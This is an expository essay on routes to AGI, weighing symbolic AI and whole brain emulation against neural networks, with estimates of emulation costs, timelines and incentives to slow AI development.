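Part of the evidence comes from evolution. Our ancestors became more intelligent by growing bigger brains, even though big heads made childbirth painful and dangerous. Birds need light skulls, so some evolved smaller neurons and packed more of them into the same space. Distant relatives of ours that evolved intelligence separately also did so by adding neurons.

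The history of AI supports the same conclusion. Engineers had spent many years building the hand-designed systems that neural networks overtook in the 2010s, whereas a student could put together a network that beat those systems. 1a3orn doesn't call this proof, but asks anyone who disagrees what their own theory predicts.

The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks because evolution had only cells to work with. It never produced a jet engine either, though jets fly faster than birds. The number of units can't be the whole explanation. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 257 billion neurons for elephants, about three times the human number, so how the neurons are arranged must also matter a great deal.

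The historical argument would have given the wrong answer in 1990. Neural networks had disappointed people for decades by then, and they succeeded only when computers and datasets became large enough. Past failure should still lower anyone's confidence in symbolic AI, but perhaps not by much. Suppose someone starts with a 50% belief that symbolic AGI is feasible, and thinks that even if it is, there was a 60% chance that nobody would have managed it by now. After seeing the failure, they should put the probability at

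0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 38%

1a3orn's claim also covers some designed systems. A Bayesian network with a billion learned nodes consists of many simple units connected together, even if people designed and understand its learning procedure. The argument therefore counts mainly against hand-written knowledge like Cyc's.

Symbolic methods have done well in mathematics when combined with neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, uses a language model to suggest extra points and lines, and a symbolic engine to work out what follows from them. On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the engine solved 14 without the language model and 25 with it. Other researchers then combined the same kind of symbolic reasoning with an algebraic method from the 1970s and solved 21 of the problems without any neural network.

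Geometry has exact rules and an exact test of whether an answer is right. An AGI would spend most of its time on problems that have neither, such as calming an angry customer. The results in geometry are good evidence that people gave up on symbolic reasoning too early in some fields, but weak evidence that it could lead to AGI.

### Emulation by late 2026

Emulation has a clearer path than symbolic AI because researchers know what they need to measure. Most figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from the Asimov Press essay.

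| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 302 | all, in about ten worms | about half | basic movement in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80% of the brain | some eye movements and swimming responses |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | all | tens of thousands | feeding and grooming circuits |
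| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | about a million | parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | small samples in patients | all neurons, with guessed wiring |

The human model is less impressive than it sounds. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual neurons, and gave each neuron between a fifth and a tenth of the usual number of connections. The model took ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity.

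In the 2024 fruit-fly model, published in *Nature*, most of the brain stayed silent during simulated feeding, and the model didn't fly, court or learn. Even the best worm model can't learn either, because the strengths of its connections never change.

Companies have made much larger claims. In March 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In Eon's video, the simulated fly rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon combined the 2024 brain model with an existing simulated body from Lausanne.

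*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that neuroscientists asked how the brain model could control the body without a model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Without one, other software has to turn the brain model's output into leg movements, so a lifelike walk may reveal little about the copied brain. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says he told the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed tests of whether an emulation has succeeded.

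A new wiring diagram of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system fills part of the gap. It covers over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections (Leong, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, 2026). Google and the Janelia research campus spent a decade on it, and the paper is in the journal *Cell* (Popular AI, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, 2026).

Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. One simulated fly steered Mario into walls. Another played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its programmer said it was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault found that most of the demos whose code he could locate don't cover the whole path from sensation to movement.

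### What a human emulation would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that reduces the correction work by a factor of about 80. That would lower Wellcome's total to roughly $290–560 million. Imaging accounts for more than half of that, so further improvements in tracing will save much less.

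Imaging is getting cheaper too. Researchers can use an absorbent polymer to swell brain tissue to about twenty times its normal size, then photograph it with ordinary light microscopes. In the Asimov Press essay, Max Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, says there is now a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

A map is only one part of an emulation. Schons's optimistic estimates for the whole job are:

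| Emulation | When | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly or young fish | in three to eight years | about $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | tens of billions of dollars |

He says that the mouse and human projects could easily cost ten times as much, and that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a large increase in funding would probably bring these dates forward, but new laboratories take years to build and staff.

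Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. But the safety argument for emulation relies on copying a particular trusted person. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and true emulation, which could put it in the dip just short of true emulation on his J-shaped curve.

### What partial success would give away

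Before researchers can emulate a human brain, they will have accurate models of single neurons, then of small circuits, then of the rules by which connections change as an animal learns. Other developers could use any of these models to build neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considered the least safe kind. One critic concludes that emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, and that it is much more likely to succeed only partly.

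Leaving out the learning rules, the most dangerous part, wouldn't solve this problem. A copy of only the brain's fast electrical signals, without the slower changes behind learning, might behave like a person for half a minute, but it couldn't form new memories or work out anything that takes longer. A useful upload would need the learning rules, which are also what a builder of neuromorphic AI would most like to have.

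Researchers could fill gaps in their knowledge by training the model until it performs well. But it is easier to train a system to be useful than to be like a particular person. Filling each gap this way would make the system more capable without making it more human, and would show other developers how to do the same. Keeping everything secret until the end would be very hard for a project that lasts decades and needs many kinds of specialist.

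Some people already want such results. Flourish, a company that has reportedly raised $500 million, hopes brain data will help it discover the brain's core algorithm.

So far, neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day. That estimate covers modest spending in the near future, however, while the critic is worried about a project close to success. Both could be right, in which case the danger would grow as the research progressed.

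### Maps and probes

Byrnes agrees that a project close to a true human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge first. But he thinks mapping the brain's connections is different from learning its algorithms, and he strongly supports some mapping projects.

His reason is that the brain has two very different parts. He thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer, runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. Small laboratories can already study a patch of it in great detail, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little more about how it learns. Deeper regions contain a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. Byrnes expects the basis of compassion to be among them. Researchers work out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take three centuries at that rate. A map would help them choose which to study first.

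Someone could build an AGI without knowing how compassion works, so learning how it works would do little to speed up AGI, but it might help make a brain-like AGI kinder. The critic answered that funders are bad at telling which projects will improve safety without speeding up AI much, since some earlier safety research ended up speeding it up. Even if Byrnes is right, he has defended brain mapping as a way to make brain-like AGI safer, not as a way to get emulation first.

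Eth wants emulation to come first and looks for technologies that would favour it. Better computers help every route, and they might let someone produce an AGI by brute force without understanding it. Neuroscience helps both neuromorphic AI and emulation. Eth thinks nanoscale neural probes would help emulation most, because they could record what happens inside many living neurons and synapses at once. Nobody had built them when he wrote in 2017.

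Electron microscopes show only dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes reach few cells. Eth argues that neurons process a good deal of information internally, so an emulation needs measurements that only probes could provide. A neuromorphic AI doesn't have to match any real brain, so its builders could fill the same gaps with algorithms of their own. (Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning dead brains and experimenting on neurons in the laboratory might be enough for emulation, which would make probes less important.)

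Probes would speed up neuromorphic AI as well, but Eth expects neuromorphic AI and emulation to arrive close together, so a small advantage could change which comes first. For example, if neuromorphic AGI would arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2062, and probes brought those dates forward to 2055 and 2054, emulation would come first instead. Probes would also bring neuromorphic AGI forward relative to AGI built from scratch, but if AGI built from scratch is due in 2035 or 2090, a five-year gain would not change which of those two comes first.

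Probes, Eth's favourite technology, would record the processes inside living neurons that probably control learning, so they could reveal what the critic most wants to keep hidden. The wiring maps that Byrnes favours come from dead tissue and show much less of these processes. With neural networks so far ahead in 2026, probes would most likely affect only which brain-based technology comes second.

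### Who would choose a weaker system

Developers used symbolic reasoning in AlphaGeometry because it helped the system solve more problems. It would be much harder to persuade a company to adopt a method that was safer but less capable, because the company would bear the cost while most of the benefit went to other people.

Suppose a riskier system would earn a company €10 billion more than a safe one, but adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs the world €10 trillion. The expected damage is €100 billion. If the company is worth €500 billion, it can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only €5 billion. On average, it makes more money by choosing the riskier system, even if its managers estimate the danger correctly. And if one company out of ten chooses the safe system anyway, the other nine can still cause the catastrophe.

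People pay for safer methods when a customer or regulator insists. Driverless trains have run on line 14 of the Paris Métro since 1998 using control software whose critical parts the developers proved correct. The trains have one well-defined job, though, and no rival operator could take the line's passengers by skipping the proof. Laws requiring AI companies to insure against the full damage they might cause would give them more financial reason to use safer methods, if insurers could estimate the risk and pay the claims.

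Uploads would be at an even greater disadvantage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. Running it would cost around $40,000 an hour. Since it would work at up to five times human speed, work that takes a human an hour would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Few employers would pay 40 to 200 times as much unless they needed one particular person's judgement.

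The speed limit also weakens the case for having uploads do safety research. Salamon's four-year lead would give them 20 years of thinking time instead of 4,000. Better chips and simpler models of neurons could improve these figures, but they would make other AI cheaper too.

### Slowing down the leaders

If companies won't choose a slower route, governments could hold back the faster one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

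Slowing development by a year or two would give people more time to test neural networks and improve their safeguards. It would hardly affect the choice between kinds of AGI, since human emulation is at least two decades away on Schons's optimistic estimate and nobody has a credible date for symbolic AGI. To get either one first, governments would have to stop progress for a very long time. If an international ban had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of its lasting 20 years would be

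0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The effect of a ban would also depend on what it restricted. A limit on the size of training runs would hold back large neural networks but might not affect Goertzel's system, which he expects to run on ordinary computers. Many neuromorphic projects could also fall outside the limit. Byrnes warns that researchers seeking more powerful AI than language models already describe their work as safer or easier to control, and could use public worry about language models to win support. A ban might then move talent and money towards the kind of AI that Bostrom feared most.

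### Using AI to build the alternative

AI could greatly speed up parts of the work on both alternatives. A language model could write 25 million entries like Cyc's in about a billion tokens, at 40 tokens each. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, that would cost $10,000 to $30,000. But checking each entry for one minute would take a person about 417,000 hours, or more than 200 working years. If people left the checking to the model, the readable rules would be only as reliable as the neural network that wrote them. Cyc's history also suggests that a large store of facts isn't enough, so AI would have to supply new ideas about how to learn and reason with them.

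Emulation depends on physical work that computers can't hurry. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up tracing, because dozens of steps have to happen in order and many involve chemistry on real tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the extreme case in which AGI arrives tomorrow and works on emulation immediately:

| Step | Time needed |
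| --- | --- |
| Working out how neurons behave and change | 3–12 months |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before experiments can start, and each failed test adds time. The estimated total is about 7 to 20 months, or roughly six if almost everything goes right. An AI able to compress decades of research into that time would be an AGI, so emulation could no longer come first. Emulation might still arrive before far more powerful AI if people stopped improving AI while they waited.

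That leaves a narrow opportunity for anyone funding emulation today. Suppose emulation would take T months after AGI, and that a halt to further AI development is equally likely to collapse at any moment, with an average length of L months. The chance that the halt lasts long enough is

e^(−T/L)

If T and L are both 12, the chance is about 37%. The analysis estimates that spending $100 million now would shorten T by about 0.3 months, which raises the chance by less than one percentage point. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt, so the spending would matter in only about 1% of cases. Both 10% figures are guesses. Raising each to 50% would increase that 1% to 25%, but the money would still shorten T by only about nine days.
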